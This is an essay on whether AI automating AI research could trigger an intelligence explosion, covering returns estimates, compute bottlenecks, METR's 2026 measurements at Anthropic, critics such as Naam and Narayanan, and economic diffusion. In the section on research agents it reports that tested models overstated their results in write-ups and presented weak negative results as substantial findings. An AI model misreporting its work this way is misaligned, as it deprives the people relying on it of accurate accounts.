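Software seems to give better returns than the economy as a whole. Erdil and colleagues estimated a returns ratio of about 0.83 for the chess program Stockfish. Their ranges were 0.82 to 2.42 for computer vision, 0.46 to 3.67 for reinforcement learning (in which software learns by trial and error), and 1.28 to 6.90 for programs that solve logic problems. The first two ranges include 1, so they are consistent with either an acceleration or a slowdown. *GATE* (2025), a model of how AI automation could affect the economy, takes a typical value of 1.25 from this work. With its default values of λ = 0.4 and β = 0.32, r would be 1.08.

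The estimated returns ratio also depends on what counts as research effort. For a chess program, the count might include only the people who improve that program, or everyone in the world who works on game-playing software. A small new field can grow much faster than the larger field around it, so a narrow count often gives a lower returns ratio. Erdil and colleagues also warn that software may have improved partly because researchers had more computing power for experiments. If so, some of the gains credited to researchers came from the added computing power.

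### Estimates for AI research

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, written by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson in 2025, argued from evidence of this kind that AI feedback could overcome diminishing returns. Later that year, Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, estimated the returns ratio at the moment when AI first fully automates AI research. They began with computer vision, where training efficiency had doubled about 1.4 times for each doubling of the number of researchers, and made five adjustments:

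1. More efficient training also makes it possible to train more capable models, so they doubled the ratio to 2.8.
2. Improvements after the main training run, such as fine-tuning and better prompting, raised it to about 4.
3. Computing power for experiments would stop growing in their scenario, which lowered it to about 3.
4. Researchers would no longer get ever larger computers, each with its own easy discoveries, which lowered it to 1.7.
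5. Returns would probably worsen before AI could automate the research, which lowered it to 1.2.

Their range is 0.4 to 3.6, and the median depends heavily on judgement. The first adjustment uses a factor of 2. Small machine-learning experiments suggested about 1.7, which would make the final ratio about 1.0, and studies of human productivity suggested about 2.5, which would make it 1.5.

An effective λ/β ratio of 1.2 also means much weaker acceleration than r = 1.2. In Davidson and Houlden's median case, λ is 0.6, but labour is only half of the research input, and the rest is computing power for experiments, so the effective λ is 0.3. With β = 0.25, r is 1 + 0.3 − 0.25 = 1.05. Each doubling then takes only about 3 percent less time than the last. If the first took 12 months, the first ten would take 103 months in total, and the mathematical singularity would come 29 years after the start.

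Davidson and Houlden still expect fast progress, mainly because they expect a large jump at the start. They imagine a company replacing each human researcher with 30 equally capable AIs that each think 30 times as fast. They estimate that this would make software progress 2 to 32 times as fast, with a median of 8. At the median, software that had been doubling every three months would double about every 11 days. They assume that returns fall steadily as software approaches its limits. In the median case, the ratio drops below 1 after about seven of the 44 remaining doublings, and progress starts to slow. They give a 60 percent chance that the process would compress more than three years of AI progress into one year, and a 20 percent chance that it would compress more than ten.

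Cunningham and colleagues ask instead how strong the feedback already is, while people still do part of the work. They multiply three quantities, and an acceleration can sustain itself only if the product is above 1:

- The return to research is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. Algorithmic efficiency is how little computing power it takes to train a model of given ability. They assume that efficiency and research effort both triple every year, so the return is 1.
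- The response of AI capabilities to algorithmic efficiency comes from the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. A doubling of efficiency adds about 4.5 points.
- The response of research effort to AI capabilities is the least certain of the three. They leave it open and calculate how large it would have to be.

The answer is about 15 percent more research effort per point, where one point is the difference between Anthropic's models Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Opus 4.8. The estimate of the actual figure starts from February 2025, when studies had found no clear benefit from AI for engineers. Opus 4.8 scored 16 points more than a model from that month, and Anthropic's engineers later reported that AI had made them four times as productive. Spread over 16 points, that is about 9 percent per point, which makes the product of the three quantities about 0.56.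 The true value may be even lower, because people tend to overestimate how much AI helps them.

But the result depends on the assumption that algorithmic efficiency triples every year. Cunningham and colleagues also cite an estimate that it grows tenfold a year. If that is right and research effort still triples, the threshold falls to about 7 percent, below the observed 9 percent. If research effort has grown faster than they assume, the threshold rises again. The 9 percent is also an average over more than a year in which AI was becoming more useful to researchers, so the latest models may add more per point. Two of the economists called the calibration "very loose" in a note for METR and said they couldn't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

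The simple model treats AI labour as just a number of copies, which implies that enough weak researchers can always replace a brilliant one. In the most recent estimate, *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) finds this implausible, because it would mean that some number of first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. His model therefore separates capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, from efficiency, how much of that work AI can do with a given amount of computing power.

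An explosion needs both efficiency and capability to improve fast enough. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that AI can't do limit overall progress. If only capability improves, the company has to spread the same chips over more tasks. The unautomated tasks limit research less than one might expect, because people can move to them from the automated ones and more of one kind of work can partly make up for less of another. Under Tadepalli's assumptions, unlimited AI labour could raise research output up to six-fold once AI can do half of all tasks, and more than 300-fold once it can do nine-tenths. If no task could make up for another, the limit at nine-tenths would be ten-fold, as in Thorstad's example of an algorithm with one part that can't be sped up.

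Tadepalli estimates a returns ratio of 3.45 for capability and 1.07 for efficiency (range 0.45 to 2.52). An explosion occurs in 49 percent of simulations. The largest source of uncertainty is how fast AI efficiency is improving, and published estimates of that rate differ by a factor of ten. An explosion occurs in none of the simulations in the slowest fifth for efficiency progress and in 85 percent of those in the fastest fifth.

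Davidson and Houlden's median of 1.2 and Tadepalli's 1.07 for efficiency are both just above 1, while Cunningham and colleagues' figures give 0.56. The estimates differ partly because Davidson and Houlden describe a company after full automation, and Cunningham and colleagues describe a company today. But none of the estimates is precise enough to distinguish an explosion from a slowdown, and changing one reasonable assumption can move any of them to the other side of 1.

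### How long does each round take?

Another weakness of the growth equation is that it assumes every tiny improvement speeds up research immediately. A company actually has to find an improvement, test it and often train a new model before it can benefit. Ord shows that this delay, called the generation time, determines whether a mathematical singularity is possible.

In 1985 Ray Solomonoff, one of the founders of AI research, described how computing speed could reach infinity in 4 years. In his scenario, AI takes over the research that keeps Moore's law going, so each time computing speed doubles, the AIs work twice as fast and need half as long for the next doubling. The doublings take 2 years, then 1 year, then half a year, and so on.

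If no round can take less than three months, however fast the researchers think, the rounds take 24, 12 and 6 months, then 3 months each. After 4 years, computers are 32 times as fast instead of infinitely fast. Growth is faster than exponential while the rounds are getting shorter, and exponential after that. But speed is then doubling every three months, eight times as often as at first, and after 6 years computers are about 8,000 times as fast.

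Ord's theorem covers every process that improves in separate rounds. It says that A reaches infinity in finite time if and only if two conditions hold:

1. Infinitely many rounds take only a finite amount of time in total.
2. The improvements from those rounds add up without limit.

The first condition requires the generation time to shrink fast enough that the total length of all the rounds is finite. If the rounds take 1 year, 1/2 year, 1/3 year and so on, the generation time approaches zero, but the total grows without limit, and there is no singularity however much each round adds to A. If the nth round takes 1/n^1.01 years, which is only slightly less, the total is finite. A singularity is then possible even if the nth round adds only 1/n to A, because those shrinking gains still add up to infinity.

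Growth can still be extremely fast without a singularity. Suppose the level of AI, A, starts at 1, and each round of improvement takes a year and adds A² to A. A rises to 2, 6, 42 and 1,806 over the first four years and passes three million after five. It grows far faster than exponentially but is finite at every date. The continuous equation with r = 2 and the same starting values would reach infinity after one year. So r above 1 means a singularity only if the feedback has no minimum delay.

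Ord thinks there is very likely a minimum time that each loop of AI improvement can take. Improving the software that surrounds a model may take seconds, designing a better training process may take months, and replacing today's chip-making machines may take decades. The fastest loops change only a small part of what makes AI better at research, so they would probably run out of improvements unless the slower loops also made progress. Ord therefore expects AI progress to accelerate as machines replace human researchers, then continue at a faster exponential rate, and finally level off.

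Training time may not slow AI progress much at first. In one version of Davidson and Houlden's model, an AI company uses some of its software gains to shorten training runs whenever progress speeds up. This hardly changes their results, though the model has no hard minimum length for a training run.

A few months of accelerating growth would not prove that a singularity was coming. If some measure of AI grew by 10, 20 and then 30 percent in successive months, a forecaster using the simple equation might infer that r was above 1 and calculate when the measure would become infinite. But if the growth rate kept rising by ten percentage points each month, the measure would never become infinite. Ord concludes that nobody can confirm or rule out an explosion from returns over a limited period without strong assumptions about what comes later. Knowing how long each round of improvement takes would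 help, and Ord suggests requiring AI companies to report it.

### Can AI labour replace chips and experiments?

AI researchers need a lot of computing power to test their ideas. If a company suddenly had a hundred times as many researchers but no more chips, each would have a hundredth as much computing power for experiments. The extra researchers might choose and design experiments so well that this hardly mattered, or they might spend most of their time waiting to run them.

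Economists describe this with the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), which measures how easily one input can replace another. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, worked out what each possibility implies. The table illustrates their conditions for labour and computing power that matter equally at the start, using λ = 0.6 and β = 0.25 as in Davidson and Houlden's median case:

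| Can labour replace computing power? | Research effort with 100 times the labour | Long-run r | r in this example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poorly (σ = 0.5) | 2 times | 1 − β | 0.75 |
| Moderately (σ = 1) | 10 times | 1 − β + λ/2 | 1.05 |
| Easily (σ = 2) | 30 times | 1 − β + λ | 1.35 |

In the top row, even infinitely many AI researchers could only double research effort. After that, progress depends on the chips, and r is the same as for a fixed human workforce. An explosion would then require ideas to get easier to find. Whitfill and Wu consider this fairly implausible, because human researchers alone could then have caused an explosion. In the bottom row, computing power hardly matters in the long run, and Jones's model with AI labour applies in full.

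Whitfill and Wu looked at how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek divided their resources between staff and computing power from 2014 to 2024 to find out which row is closest to reality. Computing power became much cheaper relative to wages over that period. If companies respond by using a lot more computing power per researcher, the two are good substitutes. This method gave σ = 2.58, which would make a software explosion possible.

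But AI models also grew enormously over those years, so a useful experiment may have needed much more computing power in 2024 than in 2014. When Whitfill and Wu used the number of experiments close to the size of the largest models, instead of raw computing power, they estimated σ at about zero. If σ were exactly zero, adding researchers would not help without more large experiments.

It is hard to choose between the two results. Whitfill and Wu had only 27 data points and no direct figures for research computing power, which they assumed was always one-third of the computing power used for training. They have better data for the first method, but if raw computing power were the right measure, accounting for model size should not have changed the answer so much.

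The disagreement is largely about how much researchers can learn from small experiments. If an experiment at a thousandth of full size reliably predicts the full-sized result, a company can test a thousand ideas with the computing power of one full-sized run. But this advantage has to keep growing to remove the bottleneck. If AI systems doing research are no better than people at drawing conclusions from small experiments, the company starts from a higher level and then meets the same limit.

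There is some evidence that computing power doesn't limit AI progress very tightly. Davidson and Houlden cite interviews in which AI researchers said that with a tenth of the computing power they would make progress about 40 percent more slowly. They also argue that software kept improving even though companies could not run more full-sized experiments over time, since models grew along with the supply of chips. However, the interviews are about losing chips, so they do not show what would happen if a company kept adding researchers for years without adding chips.

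Even good new algorithms might need more chips before they are useful. Cunningham and colleagues describe evidence that algorithmic progress has mostly helped very large training runs. In the extreme case, better algorithms would not improve AI until developers had enough computing power to use them. But researchers may have found algorithms that suit large computers because they expected to have them. If the supply of chips stopped growing, researchers would have a reason to look for algorithms that work well on the chips they have.

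AI might also speed up only some parts of the work of improving AI. For this reason, Cunningham and colleagues expect AI progress to come in spurts, each ending when the parts that AI can't improve become the main cost.

All of this assumes that the supply of chips stays fixed, which is reasonable for a few months but not for many years. More capable AI can earn more money or attract more investment, and companies can spend that money on chips and on collecting data. Cunningham and colleagues show that these economic loops add to the feedback from better software, so the two together could sustain an acceleration that software alone could not. It would be slower than one driven by software alone, because companies would have to keep raising money, building data centres and finding enough electricity.

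## Do measurements of AI research in 2026 show an explosion beginning?

Measurements in 2026 show that AI progress sped up at one leading company, and that AI itself was probably the main cause. They don't show whether this feedback will sustain itself. METR, which worked inside Anthropic for eleven weeks, concluded that the pace of progress there had about doubled. The technologist Ramez Naam calculated that the feedback would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. Both findings can be true, because feedback can double the pace of progress and still be too weak to keep raising it.

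### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR had the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff at Anthropic. They interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR took no payment, though Anthropic provided free access to its models.

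Most of the METR staff on the project judged that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though 1.3 or 3 times as fast would not have surprised them. Their main evidence was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

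Other reasonable ways of analysing the scores gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR offers two explanations for the lower figure. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make the later rise look too steep, or other developers may tune their models more closely to benchmarks than Anthropic does.

Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR's researchers were confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain the acceleration, and that they saw no obvious bottleneck that would stop it from continuing over the next year. They guess that AI accounts for about 80 percent of the current acceleration, though other factors probably mattered more when it began in late 2025.

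Outsiders can't check that guess. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses at the start that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so publishing it might not settle the matter.

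Anthropic's own estimate was close to METR's. In August the company published a document saying that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes the private version, which put the central estimate just below two and called it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but says the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

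Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, concedes that someone who looked only at released models could see a single jump, at Claude Mythos, and otherwise no change in pace. Recent internal models, however, helped raise the estimated speed-up from about 1.7 to 1.9. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had forecast a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 for the year.

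### What the index measures and what it leaves out

No single benchmark can track AI for long, because models soon get nearly everything right. The index therefore combines many benchmarks with item response theory, a statistical method that also underlies many school tests. It gives each model an ability C and each benchmark a difficulty D, and chooses the values that best fit this equation:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

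The number *a* measures how sharply a benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. A model whose ability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50 percent on it. If ten more points of ability triple the odds of a correct answer, that model would score 75 percent after gaining ten points and 90 percent after gaining twenty. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* explains that the method can compare two models that took different tests because it places models and benchmarks on the same scale. The method can also combine a company's internal benchmarks with public ones.

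How much improvement a point on the index represents depends on the equation used to calculate it, as with chess ratings. *General capability*, an essay on measuring AI progress, compares the index to IQ, where going from 115 to 130 need not be the same gain in intelligence as going from 85 to 100. A different scale could stretch the top of the range and make steady progress look like an acceleration, or compress the top and hide an acceleration. According to the essay, two measures can also speed up together because they share a flaw, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks.

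The index had accelerated once before. Epoch AI, which produces it, found that the best score had grown 90 percent faster since April 2024 than in the previous two years. That acceleration roughly coincided with the rise of reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer, and with heavier use of reinforcement learning. AI agents were doing little AI research at the time, so the pace of progress can nearly double without a strong feedback loop. METR's baseline begins in March 2024, so the acceleration at Anthropic is in addition to the earlier one.

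A new training method may speed up progress only temporarily. Early in 2026, *METR Time Horizons*, a LessWrong post, argued that the length of tasks AI could complete was growing about tenfold a year because developers were rapidly increasing the share of compute they spent on reinforcement learning. A company can raise that share from 1 percent to 10 and then to 50, but not past 100, so the post predicted a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027. METR's estimate suggests that the slowdown had not happened at Anthropic by October.

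Scores on well-specified tasks also leave out much of what a researcher does, such as choosing a question or noticing that an approach has failed. Progress may be slower even on tests with clear answers if developers haven't trained models for them. Epoch AI looked for the 2024 acceleration in four measures and didn't find it in one of them, WeirdML V2, where a model gets five attempts to submit working code and can't use outside tools. Epoch suggested that recent training had not focused on such conditions.

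### From lines of code to research speed

Anthropic reported that the amount of code each of its engineers merged per day stayed flat from 2021 to 2024, but that by the second quarter of 2026 the typical engineer was merging eight times as much as in 2024. The company accepts that this overstates the gain in productivity, and people have since argued about how much research the extra code represents.

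Thomas Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, calculated that coding agents alone had more than doubled the effective output of Anthropic's researchers. Others at METR disagree. A simple model shows how an eightfold rise in code can shrink to a doubling. Suppose that

research output = code^s × other work^(1 − s)

where s is the weight of code in research. If the other work stays the same and s is one-third, eight times as much code doubles research output, because the cube root of 8 is 2. If s is one-half, output rises 2.8-fold. Kwa assumes that a line of code is worth as much as it was before 2025. If AI writes twice as many lines to do the same job, useful code has increased only fourfold, and the lower figure drops from 2 to about 1.6.

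Surveys of engineers don't resolve this question. In a survey by METR (2026), the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, but estimates of the increase in the value of the work ranged from 1.4-fold to twofold. Value can rise less than speed if many of the extra tasks people finish are unimportant. In May, METR (2026) concluded that a staff survey Anthropic had cited was weak evidence, partly because of its small sample and the way it framed the questions.

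Anthropic's engineers reported a fourfold productivity gain. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* explains that, taken literally, this would require AI to be as useful as letting every technical employee do four hours of work in each hour, including meetings, reading and thinking. According to the post, a gain that large is very unlikely.

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, approached the question from the other end. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, asks how much faster researchers must be working if overall progress has doubled:

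1. Progress comes from more training compute and from better software. If each contributed half of the earlier progress and compute still grows at its old rate, software has to improve three times as fast to double the total. Cotra uses a range of two to three.
2. Researchers need compute for experiments as well as labour. If the two matter equally, tripling the speed of software progress takes nine times the labour, since the square root of 9 is 3. The range becomes four to nine.
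3. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, so it takes more and more labour just to maintain the new pace. Cotra's estimate for today is therefore about ten.

Anthropic's staff informally report a figure of about twelve. Cotra says her estimate is very uncertain, and it depends heavily on the starting point. If progress is only 1.4 times as fast, the same steps give about 3.2 before the last adjustment. Cotra derives the tenfold gain from the acceleration and assumes that AI caused the acceleration, so the result isn't independent evidence that AI caused it.

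### Naam's case that the feedback is too weak

Naam (2026) made the best-known recent case against an explosion in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, published in September, five weeks before METR's assessment. Naam agrees that AI is already helping to improve itself and expects very rapid progress. But he argues that companies need exponentially more resources to keep up the present pace, that ideas are getting harder to find, and that ever better AI may be necessary just to stop progress from slowing. He also saw no sign of runaway acceleration in the available data, and concluded that the self-improvement loop would need to be "roughly 5–10× stronger to sustain itself".

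Cunningham and colleagues set the threshold for a self-sustaining loop at a strength of 1, so a loop that needs to be five to ten times stronger has a strength of 0.1 to 0.2. On their main assumptions, a loop of strength 1 would have doubled research effort with every 4.5-point rise in the index, which is a twelvefold increase over the 16 points between a model from February 2025 and Claude Opus 4.8.

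The table applies the same arithmetic to weaker loops. In a loop of strength s, each round of gains is s times as large as the one before. The last column gives the total of all rounds, 1 + s + s² + ..., which equals 1/(1 − s) when s is below 1.

| Strength of the loop | Rise in research effort over 16 points | Long-run pace, compared with no feedback |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.3 times | 1.1 times |
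| 0.2 | 1.6 times | 1.25 times |
| 0.5 | 3.4 times | 2 times |
| 0.56 | 4 times | 2.3 times |
| 1 | 12 times | keeps rising |

Naam's range corresponds to the top two rows, where AI would have made research only 30 to 60 percent more productive since February 2025 in this model. Cunningham and colleagues' figure of 0.56 comes from the fourfold gain that Anthropic's engineers reported, but that calculation counts only labour as research effort. If experiments matter as much as labour, as Cotra assumes, four times the labour only doubles research effort, and the strength falls to 0.28, not far from Naam's range.

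The same correction applies to Cotra's tenfold gain, which would otherwise be close to the threshold. Ten times the labour raises research effort 3.2-fold, which gives the loop a strength of about 0.47. But Cunningham and colleagues also cite an estimate that the efficiency of AI software grows tenfold a year instead of threefold. At that rate, the strength roughly doubles, to just below 1. The available data are therefore consistent with both a loop as weak as Naam's and one strong enough to nearly sustain itself.

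METR's results are the most direct challenge to Naam. He wrote that there was no runaway acceleration, and METR then found that progress at Anthropic had sped up, mostly because of AI. A doubling of pace is not runaway acceleration, but it is well above the 11 to 25 percent increase that a feedback loop of 0.1 to 0.2 would produce in the long run. METR's figures therefore suggest a stronger loop, unless the speed-up is temporary or the true figure is near the bottom of METR's range.

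Naam's argument is weakest where it uses the present feedback loop to predict a future one. He asks whether even fully autonomous AI research would cause an explosion, but the feedback measurable today comes from laboratories where people still choose what to work on. Its strength could change as AI takes over more tasks. In Tadepalli's model, the possible gain from AI labour grows steeply as AI takes over the last tasks, so a loop could look weak for years and strengthen quickly near the end. Naam acknowledges that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI progress, and calls for better data. Noah Smith, the economics blogger who published the essay, remained agnostic because the case rests on so many assumptions.

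### Can AI agents do the inventive part of research?

Giving AI a research problem is a more direct test of how close it is to automating research. In Epoch AI's *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), models tried to invent a training method as good as a recent human one they had not seen. With thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 percent of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2 percent. Both overstated their results in their write-ups. Two newer models did better without fully solving the task, but they had already seen the human method, so their results are weak evidence that they could invent one.

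Epoch's test had a measurable goal, which many research questions lack. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave the central questions of two unpublished papers to agents running on Claude Opus 4.8. Each agent had six days, $3,000 for model use, further credits for experiments, and web access. The researchers who wrote the two papers then graded the results as if reviewing them for a leading conference.

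Both authors rejected the agents' papers, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had done all the engineering without human help, and their first ideas closely resembled those of the original authors. But the agents tested these ideas on small or artificial datasets and presented weak negative results as substantial findings. They dropped their most ambitious aims within the first ten hours. AI reviewers never accepted the drafts in dozens of rounds of revision, and the agents mostly responded by adding caveats.

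The authors knew that AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approaches. Two papers are also a very small sample. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the experiments with GPT-5.6 Sol and OpenAI's own agent software, and saw nearly all the same failures. Stronger models have come out since. AI companies can also use far more compute on a problem than outside researchers can, but the agents in the main experiments left more than half of their model budget unspent. A larger budget wouldn't have helped them much without better judgment about how to use it.

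These failures are compatible with METR's findings, because a company can progress much faster if people supply the ideas and AI carries them out. AI has also done well in research that a computer can score. Kirgis and colleagues cite experiments in which agents beat human experts at speeding up the training of a small language model and at using weaker models to train stronger ones. It is still unclear how much of AI research consists of work like this.

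The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel wrote in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026) that he had recently come to expect AI that matches the best human researchers within a couple of years, and superintelligence by 2030. Eleven days later, he answered critics in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026). One reader, who used AI at work and saw no sign of such progress, doubted that Patel used it in a real job. Patel agreed that today's AI is worse than people at most work and can't edit his videos. But he expects AI that is unusually good at AI research to produce as much progress in one year as there was between GPT-3 and GPT-6, which would also improve its other skills.

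Another critic, Cindy Wu, objected that the hard part is deciding what to measure. If researchers choose a poor metric, an AI will learn to satisfy it without becoming more capable. Patel replied that good metrics already exist, such as how well a model predicts text it has never seen, how fast it masters an unfamiliar video game, or how many open mathematical problems it solves. Improvements in AI also tend to carry over to other tasks. Engineers invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, for translation, but it also works for images.

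Patel also addressed the objection that progress depends on data rather than algorithms. He and a Princeton student compared public training datasets and model designs from 2019 to 2026, and found that better data explained more of the progress than better model designs did. But the data had improved mainly because machine-learning researchers found better ways to filter text and generate artificial text, so AI that could do their work could also improve the data.

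This is a good answer to the claim that AI would run out of human experts to learn from. Patel's reply to Wu is less convincing, because Epoch's models had a clear target and still recovered little of the human method's gain. Researchers can use a metric to check whether an idea works, but they still have to come up with the idea, and they can't try everything when each test takes an expensive training run.

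Nathan Lambert expects a less dramatic outcome, which he calls "lossy self-improvement". Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* lists three requirements for an explosion: models can keep building better models, each generation improves by more than the last, and the process loses no efficiency. Lambert expects AI to become central to AI development, but he also expects friction to weaken all three, so that progress looks closer to a straight line in retrospect. In *Where I stand on RSI* (Lambert, 2026), he accepted that thousands of agents now work fairly productively inside the leading companies, but thought the culture around those companies exaggerated the risks.

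The failures that Kirgis and colleagues found are good examples of such friction. METR's estimate is evidence against linear progress at Anthropic over the past year, at least on the index. It doesn't show that each generation will bring a bigger improvement than the last, and Lambert's doubts about an explosion are most reasonable on this point.

### Is the doubling a one-off?

One doubling of pace isn't enough to distinguish an explosion from a one-off speed-up. Suppose Anthropic's pace has doubled from one unit of progress a year to two. If the cause was a single new method, the pace may stay at two or fall back towards one. If there is feedback but it is too weak to sustain an acceleration, the pace might rise to 2.5, then 2.75, and level off at three. In an explosion, it might rise to four and then eight.

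Cotra calculates that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. That condition is doubtful, because the same index began rising nearly twice as fast in 2024 for reasons that had little to do with AI doing research.

Another year of data would help only if the change is large. If the estimate doubled again, from 1.9 to 3.8, and the uncertainty grew in proportion, the new interval would be about 3.0 to 5.6, just above the present one of 1.5 to 2.8. A rise from 1.9 to 2.3 would be too small to distinguish from measurement error. Detecting a gradual acceleration will require more precise measurements or several more years of data.

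A pace that stays at two would be ambiguous. By Cotra's third step, AI has to help more each year just to maintain that pace, so the feedback would be real but too weak to raise it further. If the pace falls while AI does a growing share of the work, diminishing returns outweigh AI's contribution, as Naam and Lambert expect.

The clearest sign of an explosion would be AI progress that speeds up from one model generation to the next while compute, staff and spending grow no faster than before. The speedup would have to appear on tests that developers had not trained their models for, because better benchmark preparation could otherwise produce the same pattern. Even then, a few generations wouldn't show how long the acceleration would last.

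Direct tests could give an earlier warning. Epoch AI has divided the work of an AI company into more than sixty tasks and rated from 0 to 5 how far AI automates each one. Researchers could use these ratings to track which tasks still depend on people. They could also repeat Epoch's October experiment with every new model, using a different unpublished human method each time. If the share of the gain that models recover climbs from 15 percent towards 100, models will have started supplying ideas alongside people, and the loop strengths that Naam and others calculated from earlier data will be out of date.

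## Would rapid self-improvement change the world as rapidly?

An AI company's models could improve themselves quickly while the rest of the world changed slowly. A better model has little effect on the economy until people build products with it, learn to use them and reorganise their work, and most of that happens outside the company. Many people who make this objection expect AI to matter as much as electricity did, but only after decades of change.

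### AI as normal technology

The best-known version of the objection comes from Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, and Sayash Kapoor. In April 2025 they published *AI as Normal Technology* with the Knight First Amendment Institute. They count electricity and the internet as "normal" technologies too, so the word doesn't mean minor. Narayanan's keynote *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026) divides the route from laboratory to economy into four stages:

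1. Methods: researchers make models more capable.
2. Products: developers turn models into something people can use, such as a coding agent.
3. Early adoption: users find out by trial and error what the product is good for.
4. Adaptation: organisations, industries and laws change to suit the technology.

The diminishing returns and chip shortages that may slow AI research affect only the first stage. Products have to be reliable as well as capable. If an agent completes 70 percent of its tasks and always succeeds at the same ones, a company can hand those over and leave the rest to staff, but if it fails unpredictably, somebody has to check everything. Narayanan's team tested models that three leading companies had released over about two years. Accuracy rose sharply, but reliability rose by only five or ten percentage points.

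Some failures appear only in real use. Cotra and Narayanan discuss self-driving cars and travel-booking agents, which learn from real-world mistakes, in *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?* Collecting that experience takes time, and people may not want to be test subjects.

Counting users also makes adoption look faster than it is. In a later guide to *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor point out that almost a year after reasoning models came to ChatGPT, fewer than 1 percent of users used one on any given day. Most American doctors in one survey used AI, but only about 12 percent asked it for a second opinion on a diagnosis, up from 11 percent a year earlier. These figures, from 2024 and 2025, are a poor guide to use today, but they illustrate how far use can lag behind access.

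Narayanan expects adaptation to be the slowest stage. When electricity arrived, factory owners tried to replace only their steam engines, which didn't work well. It took them 40 years to learn to put power wherever they needed it and arrange the factory around an assembly line. They also had to train and hire workers differently.

Software is an early test, because programmers adopted AI sooner than most. Narayanan estimates that coding and debugging were only about a third of a software engineer's work. The rest is deciding what to build, then testing it, delivering it and taking responsibility for it. If AI made coding and debugging instant but left the rest unchanged, output could rise by at most half. In a September 2026 note, Narayanan wrote that many companies had AI writing nearly all their code but released software only moderately faster.

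Narayanan and Kapoor have changed their view of self-improvement. In 2025 they thought AI researchers were nowhere close to achieving it, but by July 2026 Narayanan called it achievable in the laboratory. He still denies that it would lead automatically to superintelligence or put people out of work, because the main bottlenecks are external. For example, a medical trial can take 10 to 15 years, and no amount of computing will forecast the weather precisely a year ahead.

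However, the two concede that their thesis is more likely to be wrong if self-improvement succeeds. Self-improvement shouldn't make much difference if every important bottleneck were external. The concession makes sense because at least one of their bottlenecks, reliability, is partly a property of the model, and better AI research could improve it, while trials and laws are harder for AI labs to speed up.

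### When the slowest task sets the pace

Economists apply to the whole economy the limit that Thorstad described for algorithms, where the part that can't be sped up caps the total gain. Suppose an analyst spends half of each day drafting reports and half checking them. If AI makes drafting instant, the analyst can check reports all day, and output doubles. In general, if AI makes a share s of the work a times as fast, then

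output = 1 / (s/a + 1 − s)

where 1 is the output before AI. With s at one-half, making drafting ten times as fast already raises output 1.8-fold, close to the limit of two.

Drafting and checking are complements, meaning that more of one is of little use without more of the other. The economist Charles Jones calls the slow tasks "weak links". In his example, a faulty rubber seal destroyed the space shuttle *Challenger* in 1986 although the rest of the machine worked. He also uses computing as historical evidence. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) quotes Jones as saying that an ordinary desk now holds roughly 100 million times the computing power of the best computers of the early 1970s. Over the same period, the US economy kept growing at about 2 percent a year.

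In *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) built a model of this kind for the main sectors of the US economy. They found that machines' productivity at a given task had risen at least 3 percentage points a year faster than people's. Automation therefore helps mainly by moving tasks from slowly improving humans to quickly improving machines. According to Markus' Academy's *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026), a summary of a talk by the two economists, automation accounts for around half of past growth.

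The computing example is good evidence that one input can become almost free without transforming the economy. It is weaker evidence about AI that can take over most of the tasks that computers of the past fifty years couldn't do.

### How fast could the economy grow?

Forecasts of growth differ widely. In October 2026, Anthropic's Jack Clark told economists and policymakers at an International Monetary Fund meeting to expect significant, rapid change, in a lecture Clark published in *Import AI 477*. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey 2026) reports much more modest figures from Jones and Tonetti: output would be 4 percent higher by 2040, and a growth explosion might become detectable some time after 2100. The 4 percent gain amounts to less than 0.3 percentage points of extra growth a year until 2040.

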